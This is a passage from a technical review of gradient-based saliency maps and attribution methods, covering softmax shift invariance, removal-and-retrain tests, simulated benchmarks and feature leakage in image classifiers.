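For the logarithm of a probability, start from log Pᵢ = Sᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ). Differentiating gives

∇ log Pᵢ = ∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∇Sⱼ.

A shift adds ∇g to the first term and Σⱼ Pⱼ∇g to the second. The probabilities sum to 1, so the second addition also equals ∇g and the two cancel. The gradient of the probability itself is ∇Pᵢ = Pᵢ ∇ log Pᵢ, so the shift doesn't change it either.

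Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give a further reason to prefer probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the correct answers, and a feature affects the training error only through the probability of the correct class. Computing that effect from scores would require the gradient of every class's score.

Moving the term for class i out of the sum shows how these options are related:

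∇Pᵢ = Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ) [∇Sᵢ − Σ wⱼ ∇Sⱼ], with wⱼ = Pⱼ / (1 − Pᵢ),

where the sum now runs over the rival classes only. The bracket compares the class with an average of its rivals, weighted by how probable each of them is. It is also the gradient of the log-odds, log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)). At a given input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds therefore all point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the two-class example, the bracket is the gradient of S₁ − S₂, and the lengths depend on the confidence as follows.

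| Probability of class 1 | Gradient of P₁ | Gradient of log P₁ | Gradient of S₁ − S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 0.88 | (0.105, 0.21, 0) | (0.12, 0.24, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 0.99 | (0.0099, 0.0198, 0) | (0.01, 0.02, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |

At a probability of 0.99, the factor P(1 − P) is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its value at 0.5. This shrinkage is the usual reason for avoiding probability gradients. It often makes no visible difference in a single heatmap, because software rescales the values before displaying them. It matters when someone averages gradients over many images, because confident predictions then contribute very little to the average.

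The choice between the class score and the probability also matters when the classifier is extremely confident. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes a photograph of an axolotl that a ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The Grad-CAM heatmap showed the animal when it was computed from the score, but not when it was computed from the probability.

In another photograph, of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai found the opposite problem. The score's heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, and the probability's heatmap did not. Cai's solution is to differentiate the sum of the score and the log-probability. This keeps the heatmap from vanishing, but the shift can change it again because the sum includes the plain score.

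The log-odds avoid both problems. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends them for a related task, finding the training documents that influenced a language model's answer. It shows that when gradients are taken with respect to the scores, the gradient of the usual training loss, the negative log-probability, vanishes in proportion to 1 − P, while the gradient of the log-odds does not vanish.

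### Choosing the rivals

With many classes, a comparison requires choosing rivals. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an earlier study of this choice on nine ImageNet networks. They changed each photograph in small steps, by at most 0.003 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, following the signs of different gradients. Following the class score's gradient raised the score, but to raise the probability and the accuracy, they had to subtract the strongest rival's gradient or a weighted average of all the rivals' gradients. Subtracting a plain average gave much the same result as using the class score's gradient alone.

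Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, found a similar pattern in heatmaps. On four ordinary ImageNet networks, they compared Grad-CAM maps of the class score with maps of the score minus the average of all other scores. With map values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was below 0.001 for every network. When they subtracted the highest other score instead of the average, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.09.

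These numbers help to separate two problems. Subtracting the average of the other scores removes any shift that all classes share. If this hardly alters the maps, the shared shift in these networks must be negligible, at least at the layer that Grad-CAM uses. The larger difference for the strongest rival shows that a score's heatmap can still be a poor guide to why the network preferred one class to its closest competitor. (The paper asserts that the gradients of all class scores add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1. This is true of the probabilities' gradients but not of the scores' gradients in general, as the shift shows.)

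Comparing scores doesn't protect against every kind of tampering. Piland and colleagues also fine-tuned the four networks so that their Grad-CAM maps moved to the edges of the image. On three of them, the maps made by subtracting the average changed much less than the ordinary maps, by 0.04 to 0.06 compared with 0.10 to 0.25. On the fourth, both kinds of map changed by about 0.11.

In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), researchers planted a trigger in the images so that they knew which pixels a network relied on. Gradient methods gave considerably different results for class scores and probabilities, and they located the trigger better when applied to scores.

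Recent studies often make the comparison explicit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the margin between a chosen class and a chosen alternative, so a concept can count for one class, against the other, or both. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses the score of a language model's reference answer minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. It keeps the same alternative throughout an experiment, because this difference would have a kink wherever a new alternative became the highest-scoring one. It also treats the choice of score as part of the explanation being tested.

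### Whether ordinary training produces a shift

Being able to alter a network in this way doesn't show that training produces such networks, and there is good theoretical reason to think that the simplest kind of training does not. For one training example, the derivative of the usual loss with respect to score Sⱼ is Pⱼ − tⱼ, where tⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes. The last layer computes each score as Sⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ, where h is the previous layer's output. Gradient descent therefore changes the weight vectors wⱼ by amounts that also sum to zero, so their average stays constant.

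Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived this as a conservation law, like those that follow from symmetries in physics. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes the sum of the vectors decay exponentially towards zero. Their measurements on a VGG-16 network matched the prediction almost perfectly. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that the last layer has no other independent conserved quantities.

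The average class score is the average weight vector times h, plus a constant. If the average vector is close to zero, the average score barely depends on the input. Even without weight decay, the random starting weights of 1,000 classes largely cancel, leaving an average about 3% as long as a typical weight vector. This fits the tiny differences that Piland and colleagues measured.

Language models are different because developers usually train them with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. Rare tokens have smaller gradients, so Adam scales their updates up more than those of common tokens, and the updates no longer add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trained models with 125 to 760 million parameters and measured the ratio of the length of the average output vector to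 the average length of the vectors. The ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82 with Adam, and between 0.01 and 0.03 with a modified version that uses the same divisor for all tokens. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so the effect should be much weaker there.

The drift can be large enough to disrupt training. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trace one kind of instability, in which the scores grow without limit, to this shared drift of the output vectors. As a remedy, they subtract the average vector from every output vector after each step, which changes no probability. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also suggests this drift as a reason why scores grow more at high learning rates.

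Subtracting the average vector from a finished model would be a shift of the kind Srinivas and Fleuret describe, with g equal to minus the average score. The model would give every text the same probabilities, but its score gradients would generally change. The size of the change depends on how strongly the average score varies with the text, which the length of the average vector alone does not determine. Users can avoid this uncertainty by differentiating a score difference or the log-odds.

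### A ripple in the loss

Fine ripples that break Taimeskhanov and Garreau's continuity condition can still distort the gradients of outputs that the shift does not affect. Srinivas and Fleuret imagine adding such a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. It changes the loss by at most ε but can change each derivative by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by as much as 10. The problem is greatest for confident predictions, where the original gradient of the loss is close to zero and a little noise can overwhelm it.

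The shift leaves the classifier exactly as it was, so the resulting change in the score's gradient is unrelated to its predictions. The ripple does alter the predictions slightly, and the new gradient correctly gives their slope, but that slope holds only over a tiny distance. In the example, one full wave is about 0.0006 long, so a step of one grey level, about 0.004, covers more than six waves. The gradient therefore could not predict the effect of making one pixel a single level brighter.

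## Do gradients agree with measured contributions?

Replacing a pixel usually changes it by many grey levels, so the effect on the score depends on the size of that change and the average slope over it. Features with large gradients therefore have large effects if all features are about equally far from their neutral values and the slopes stay roughly constant over that distance. Neither condition has to hold for a trained network, but both might hold closely enough for a saliency map to identify the pixels whose removal changes the score most. Researchers have tested this on image networks, where the true contributions are unknown, and on artificial problems with contributions chosen by the experimenters.

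### Removing parts of a photograph

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* describes an early large test that altered the images but not the network. The researchers divided each photograph into 9-by-9-pixel squares, ranked the squares by a heatmap and replaced them with random values, starting with the highest-ranked. After each replacement, they recorded how far the predicted class's score had fallen. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and averaged the falls, so a heatmap did well if the score dropped early. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared every heatmap with a random order of squares.

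The gradient heatmaps showed the size of the derivatives, as a saliency map does. On two collections of scenes, they did worse than the random order for SUN397 but clearly better for MIT Places, at least for the first squares. The same network classified both collections, but it was trained on MIT Places. The researchers suggest that training had not shaped the network's gradients for images like those in SUN397. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the units of each layer, had the best results on all three collections.

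The researchers do not think the poor result means the derivatives were wrong. A gradient describes one particular direction of change, and slightly changing the whole image in that direction can be enough to alter the label. Their test instead measures which small regions matter when someone overwrites them with arbitrary values.

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that also covered the joint removal of many features. They say that an attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

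Σ Rᵢ (over the features in S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero),

where Rᵢ is the attribution of feature i. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. Because none of their methods can satisfy this for every n in a nonlinear model, they measured how close each one came. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of features from an input and correlated the sums of the attributions with the falls in the output. They repeated this for about a thousand inputs per dataset, on networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews.

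Removing one feature at a time gave perfect attributions for sets of one feature (n = 1), by construction, and worse ones as n grew. Integrated gradients did better for large sets. In one digit network, removing the pixels ranked highest by the one-at-a-time method lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had lowered it more. So even two methods that both measure contributions can change order within a single test. On film reviews, all the methods agreed because the shallow network was nearly linear.

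Ancona and colleagues left the saliency map out of this comparison because its values have no sign. Their sum can only grow as pixels are added to the set, whereas removing some pixels raises the score. The most similar method they tested was gradient times input. In a digit network with smooth tanh units, it matched the effect of removing pixels one at a time better than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the slopes there changed little between a pixel's value and zero. On Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

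### Retraining after removal

Sundararajan and colleagues' warning about unnatural images applies to all these tests, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises it against both Sensitivity-n and tests that delete pixels in order. (Tests that record the class score also face the density objection of Srinivas and Fleuret.)

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how serious the problem is by replacing a random 90% of the input values in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it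 had never seen such images.

In their test, remove and retrain, they therefore remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch and measure how much accuracy drops. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the values and trained five networks for each altered dataset.

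Removing the values with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing random ones on all three datasets and at every percentage removed, with the widest gap at 90%. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that blocks negative signals during the backward pass, also did worse than random. At 90%, the best and worst of these three methods were at most 5.17 percentage points apart on any dataset. An edge detector that used no information about the network did at least as well as they did.

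This result does not apply directly to saliency maps, because the ranking evidently kept the signs of the derivatives. A value with a large negative derivative would then rank near the bottom, although the network is as sensitive to it as to one with an equally large positive derivative. Squaring the derivatives ranks them by size, and Hooker and colleagues did slightly better than random with squared gradients. Their experiment is therefore evidence that gradient size is a weak guide to which values to remove, but not that it is worse than guessing.

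They added noise to each image 15 times and computed a gradient each time. Averaging the squared gradients, or taking the variance of the gradients, gave much better results. Averaging without squaring did no better than a single gradient, and sometimes worse. They could not explain the large improvement, but they noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so a scattered ranking is at a disadvantage even if it picks the right object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* supports this suspicion. It used the same test on small photographs, and blurring its heatmaps raised the results to the level of two methods whose maps were already smooth.

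Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may rely on information that the original one ignored. An artificial example by Hooker and colleagues makes the difference clear. It has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal z. All 16 contain the much stronger shared noise η, and each also has a little noise of its own, ε. A linear model can reduce the shared noise by subtracting features from one another, so it gives weight to all 16.

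Removing the twelve features without a signal makes accuracy fall quickly if the model is not retrained, because the noise no longer cancels. If the model is retrained, accuracy does not fall until some of the four informative features are removed too, because those four can cancel the noise among themselves. Hooker and colleagues regard the early fall without retraining as a false alarm. They are right if the question is where the data contain information about the label. But the original model did depend on the twelve features, and a heatmap is supposed to explain that model.

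Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some redundant information is gone. They argue that a fall is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered. A result where accuracy doesn't fall is harder to interpret. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this can also happen because the positions of the missing pixels help the new network. If a heatmap outlined a bird exactly, removing those pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole. A random ranking leaves no such clue, so it may look better by comparison than it should.

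### Removal tests in 2026

All of these tests date from 2015 to 2021 and used older kinds of network. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included plain gradients in a test with CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with text. The test divided each image into 64 regions and added them to an uninformative baseline image in ranked order. The area under the model's response curve is high if the first few regions are enough to restore the prediction.

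Methods that search for a good order of regions by running the model on masked images did much better than gradients and all the other methods without a search. On correctly classified images, a greedy search had an area of 0.843, and starting it from a better set of regions raised this to 0.868. But at each step, greedy search adds the region that most improves the model's response to a masked image, which is almost exactly what the test measures. Its lead is good evidence that a single backward pass is a poor way to find the regions that restore a prediction, but it isn't evidence about whether the gradient predicts small changes.

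*DECAF* (You, 2026) used a simpler test, which deletes each of 16 patches of an ImageNet photograph separately and compares the size of the effects with a method's ranking of the patches. Integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.242. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by deleting random combinations of patches, had 0.447, but it used the same kind of deletion as the test. On pictures of artificial birds, where the test replaced body parts differently from the methods, KernelSHAP's correlation was only 0.299.

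The reported comparisons do not include plain gradients. The closest method is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. On DINOv2, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.042, compared with 0.222 for integrated gradients. Gradients therefore do not look like a better substitute for removal in newer networks than in older ones.

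### Artificial climate data

An experimenter who writes down the function that generates the data knows every contribution in advance and needs no removal test. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this with a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map had 458 grid points, whose values were departures from the normal temperature for the season. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate effects,

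F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈),

where each Cᵢ consisted of straight pieces with different slopes and was zero at normal temperature. With normal temperature as the baseline, the contribution of grid point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). Nobody needs to choose between rival definitions here, because the effects are separate and so one-at-a-time removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give that answer for F.

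A ReLU network trained to learn F explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in test data. Mamalakis and colleagues then compared the heatmaps with the true contributions on 100,000 test maps. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal each had an average correlation of about 0.8, while the gradient and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero.

Even a perfect gradient of a linear function would have produced a correlation of zero, so that result doesn't necessarily mean the gradient failed. If Cᵢ(xᵢ) = βᵢxᵢ, the gradient is βᵢ and the contribution is βᵢxᵢ. Temperatures are above normal about as often as below, so the contribution has the same sign as the slope only about half the time. Ignoring the signs changes the result. If the slopes and temperatures are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected correlation between |βᵢ| and |βᵢxᵢ| is about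 0.62. A saliency map, which shows only sizes, could therefore look moderately accurate on a problem where the signed gradient seems useless.

Integrated gradients, one of the other methods that scored 0.8, would recover the contributions exactly if the network were identical to F. It falls short because the network differs from F. Neighbouring sea temperatures rise and fall together, so a network can predict well while dividing the effect among them differently from F. Mamalakis and colleagues also knew the true slopes, because they had drawn them at random, but they scored every method against the contributions. They conclude that gradients may still be suitable for estimating sensitivity.

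### Simulated regressions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, put two questions to the same methods and got opposite verdicts on the gradient. One of their examples is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise,

where X₂ has an average of 2, X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is either 0 or 1. A network trained on 2,000 cases had gradients close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄, and almost evenly spread gradients for X₃. These are the right derivatives, because the derivative of X₃² is 2X₃. For a case with the values (0.5, 2, 1.5, 1), the exact answers are as follows.

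| Feature | Value | Derivative | Contribution from zero | Contribution from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |
| X₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

In Koenen and Wright's main simulations, Y was a sum of twelve effects of the form βⱼg(Xⱼ), where g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, or assigned a value to each category of a categorical feature. For each feature, they correlated the attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test cases, and repeated this with 200 networks. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline and methods based on Shapley values had consistently high correlations. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but much worse on nonlinear ones.

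The plain gradient's correlations with the effects varied widely around zero for continuous features and were strongly negative for features with only two values. This is again expected when the effect is linear. The true derivative is then the same in every case, so all the variation in the network's gradient comes from imperfect training, and the correlations measure little else.

Koenen and Wright then simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected Y. For each test case, they took the ten features with the largest attributions and counted how many of them affected Y. The gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and for categorical features, even with little training data. It also did very well on nonlinear effects when training data were scarce, although Shapley-based methods overtook it with more data. Integrated gradients and gradient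 times input were less reliable. An important feature whose value is close to its baseline contributes little in that case, but its slope can still be large.

A developer who wants to know whether a model uses a person's age at all may therefore learn more from gradients than from contributions. These simulations had no correlated features or interactions, which are both common in real data.

### Chaos and the weather

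Higgs and colleagues derived a separate reference for each kind of method from the three equations of the Lorenz-63 system:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The network took x, y and z and forecast their values 0.25 time units later. The reference for the gradient comes from differentiating the equations along a trajectory, which shows how a tiny error at the start grows over that period. Multiplying these derivatives by the starting state gives the reference for gradient times input, and averaging them along a path from the mean state gives the reference for integrated gradients.

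Each method agreed best with the reference of its own kind. The sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 when method and reference matched (apart from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation) and at 0.19 to 0.33 when they did not. Someone who scored the gradient only against contributions would have rejected it even though it measured local sensitivity accurately.

The agreement was best in the unstable region between the two lobes, where the forecasts were worst, and poorer inside the lobes, where the forecasts were very accurate. Errors hardly grow inside a lobe, so a network can have the wrong gradients there and still forecast well. An accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model's gradient matches the real system's, even though backpropagation computes the model's gradient exactly.

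Weather forecasting is the clearest case in which people need to measure sensitivity. Measurements of the atmosphere contain small errors, and forecasters want to know which of them could ruin a forecast. They can find out using the adjoint of a forecasting model, which works backwards from one chosen quantity, such as the wind energy in a region, to compute its sensitivity to every variable in the starting state. Forecasters also use the adjoint to trace the causes of failed forecasts and to decide where to make extra observations.

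A removal test would make little sense here because wind, pressure and temperature constrain one another. Setting one of them to a neutral value at one place produces an atmosphere that can't exist. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically connected groups of variables together instead.

They also review several recent uses of gradients in neural weather models. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that a neural model and the adjoint of a conventional model both traced the storm's growth to the same narrow band of moisture. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used gradients through the neural model GraphCast to correct the starting conditions, which reduced errors in ten-day forecasts by 86%. But Tian and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast was about ten times as sensitive to moisture as a conventional model. Its gradients were numerically exact, so the high sensitivity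 was a fault in what the model had learned.

### Effects of the same size

Even a correct measurement of how much the output changes can hide differences in how the model behaves. You's proposed method for separating these differences is based on the role of a change rather than its location in the image. It uses two images that differ in one respect, such as the same dog on two backgrounds. Starting from the same uninformative picture, the method reveals both images in matching steps and records the difference between the model's two scores at each step.

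If the size of the final difference exceeds a threshold, differences with the same sign as the final one count as "evidence" and those with the opposite sign as "contradiction". Otherwise, all the differences count as "fragility". Suppose the differences at three steps are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. Their average size is about 0.23, of which about 0.17 is evidence and 0.07 is contradiction. If the last difference were 0.01 and the threshold 0.02, the whole average of about 0.10 would be fragility. Evidence here describes a response to a change, so it is narrower than the things in an image that support a decision.

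This method was applied to 72 image classifiers, using photographs in which only the background changed. Separate tests determined whether a model relied on the background, switched to the class that the new background suggested, or was unstable even though the background had almost no final effect. In comparisons between cases whose total response sizes differed by at most 5% but whose behaviour was different, the largest of the three components matched an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while the total size did so in 35.0%. The total size was bound to do poorly here, because a single size gives no reason to prefer one of three labels, but the result for the components shows that they contain information that the total size lacks.

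Revealing the images patch by patch instead of gradually removing a blur raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, but fragility more than quadrupled. An experimenter who recorded only the size of the response could have mistaken the increase for greater reliance on the background.

### Matching the test to the question

These experiments establish that a large gradient does not reliably mean a large contribution. The known-answer studies show that the two can differ even when the gradient is correct. It is still unclear how useful a saliency map is in a particular image network, because the removal tests differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and which network they then examine. A fair test has to start from the heatmap's intended use.

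| Intended use of the heatmap | Matching test |
|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of small changes | Change the features slightly and compare the new output with the gradient's prediction |
| Dividing the output relative to a baseline | Compare with a function whose contributions from that baseline are known |
| Finding features this network needs | Remove them from the input and keep the network |
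| Finding information the task needs | Remove them from all the data and retrain |
| Finding features the model uses at all | Include features that have no effect and see whether they rank last |

An experimenter could relate sensitivity to contribution in a trained image network by altering each region by one grey level, then by ten, and finally replacing it altogether, checking each time whether the same saliency map predicts the effect. The size of change at which its predictions fail would show how far sensitivity can stand in for contribution in that network. Bilodeau and colleagues' results for single pixels suggest that in some networks the predictions fail even for very small changes.

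## Do gradients point to the evidence in the input at hand?

An object can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so a network that recognises it must be sensitive to pixels in many places. In a given photograph, the gradient may therefore be large both where the object is and where a different object would have changed the score. Readers who treat a saliency map as evidence expect it to be bright only where the object is.

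*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) stated this expectation as a testable assumption (A), that features with larger gradient magnitudes are more relevant to the model's prediction than features with smaller ones. Shah and colleagues tested it on standard image datasets and on artificial images in which they knew where the information was, and they analyzed it in a proof about a simple network.

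### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked pixels

Their test on standard images extends remove-and-retrain, in which Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and trained a new network on the rest. Shah and colleagues keep a fraction k of the pixel values and set all others to zero. They do this once with the values that have the largest gradients and once with those that have the smallest, and train a new network of the same architecture on each version. Their score is

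DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k kept − accuracy with the bottom k kept.

For example, accuracies of 60% and 50% give a score of 10 percentage points. A random ranking has an expected score of zero. A negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful to a new network than those with large gradients.

They compared ordinary networks with networks they had made robust by adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the change to the image, of size at most ε, that most increases the error, and the network then learns from the altered image. The four datasets were SVHN (digits from house numbers), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes).

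| Dataset | Network | Score, ordinary training | Score, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and higher |
| Fashion MNIST | Two hidden layers | Close to zero at most fractions | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below 40% | Positive |

On SVHN, with 10% of the values kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary one. Larger budgets during adversarial training raised the scores on all four datasets.

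The scores were not negative for every architecture. With 20% of the values kept, the ordinary version of DenseNet-121 scored about −5, Inception V3 about 2 and VGG-11 about 1. Adversarial training raised the scores to about 15. The gap between ordinary and robust networks is therefore more consistent than the finding that ordinary gradients do worse than a random ranking.

### What retraining can establish

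To apply these scores to the original network, one must assume that the retrained networks learn the same features. Shah and colleagues call this assumption the method's major limitation, though they cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features.

If two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them, the gradient is correctly zero for the other. A new network does equally well with either pixel, so its performance would not show that the gradient identified the one the original network uses.

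*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the difference precise by defining several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. In one definition, the derivative with respect to the feature is zero at a given input. In another, the best model without the feature has no higher expected error than the best model with it. A gradient addresses the first definition, which concerns one function at one input, while retraining addresses the second, which concerns the data and a whole class of models. The paper proves that such definitions coincide under certain conditions, including that the derivative is zero at almost every input and that the other features do not determine the feature in question. Photographs often come close to violating the second of these conditions, because neighbouring pixels nearly determine one another.

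The positions of the missing pixels can also affect the result, as in the earlier example of a bird-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this effect from the information in the pixel values:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here C is the class, M is the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ is the altered image. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The left side limits how accurate a new network can be, but the test is meant to measure only the first term on the right. If the gaps are plainly visible, the last term is zero and the left side includes all the information the mask carries about the class.

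Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect.

DiffROAR uses two masks, and either could reveal something about the class. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the masked pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but noise can also reveal where pixels are missing. The negative scores therefore don't conclusively show that ordinary gradients are smaller at the more informative pixels.

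Shah and colleagues also ran the comparison without retraining, which tests the original network directly. The ResNets showed the same pattern, but the smaller networks had positive scores whether or not they were robust. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to the unfamiliar appearance of the altered images.

### A digit and a patch

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST to check their conclusion on images where they knew which pixels were informative. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which looks the same in both classes.

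Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the patch changed almost no predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' saliency maps highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

In a control experiment where the digit was always in the top block, the saliency maps of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and not the patch. These networks had learned to detect digits only at the top. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

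Shah and colleagues explain this as feature leakage, meaning that the gradient at one image highlights both the features that identify its class and the places where such features occur in other images. If digits never occur at the bottom, leakage should not cause the gradient to highlight that area. The control supports this explanation well because it changed only the position of the digit. The researchers found the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten. They also ruled out leftover randomness from the starting weights as the cause, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

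### Ten numbers

Their theorem concerns a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of several blocks. One block from the first half contains the signal, and the rest contain only a little noise. The network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if ordinary training of such a network converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that the least favourable score on any example is as good as possible. They prove that some maximum-margin classifier has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal can appear and zero in the others. The theorem does not rule out other classifiers with the same margin.

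In the smallest example, each block is a single number. An input has ten numbers, one of the first five is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The class is the sign of the nonzero number. On a convenient scale, the classifier constructed in the proof is

f = ½ ReLU(1 + s) − ½ ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

Whenever s is between −1 and 1, f equals s. The network could have learned something more complicated, but on these data it simply adds up five numbers. A robust network can solve the same task with a separate pair of units for each of the five:

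r = ½ Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)].

Here, a feature has no effect when it is between −1/3 and 1/3. If x₃ is 1 and every other feature is zero, both networks give a score of 1, but their gradients differ.

| Feature | Value | Gradient of f | Gradient times input for f | Gradient of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₆ to x₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

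(The input lies exactly on an edge between two linear regions of f. On the other side, the five equal derivatives are ½ instead of 1.)

Suppose an attacker can lower each feature by 0.35. The score f falls to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class, while r falls only to 0.375. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data. The ordinary networks gave equal weight to all five features, while those trained against changes of 0.35 highlighted only the nonzero feature.

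They prove that the gradient of r singles out the feature with the signal, but they only conjecture that adversarial training leads to r. (The conjecture is for budgets close to 0.5, and there the constants can't be right for this example, because r already gives the wrong class for budgets above 0.4.)

### A digit that is not there

Lowering either x₁ or x₃ by 0.1 lowers f by 0.1, so the gradient of f correctly measures sensitivity. But it is a wrong guide to the evidence, because only x₃ contains a signal in this input. The results on BlockMNIST can be interpreted the same way. An ordinary network's gradient may be large in the other block because a digit there could have changed the score.

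Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the maps reflect possible changes to the patch's block and that this seems natural in hindsight. They object because people use the maps to find the parts of an image most relevant to a prediction, and would conclude that the patch was one of them. Possible changes are the right answer to the question Baehrens and colleagues asked when they explained some 2s by their missing strokes.

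Measuring contributions solves the problem in the example with ten numbers, where gradient times input and setting one feature at a time to zero both single out x₃. But it does not solve the problem on BlockMNIST, where integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and three other methods also highlighted the patch in ordinary networks. One of those three was occlusion, which covers small squares of the image and records the effect without using derivatives. A likely reason is that the patch contains lines resembling pen strokes, so covering some of them may change the score even if removing the whole patch leaves the predicted class unchanged.

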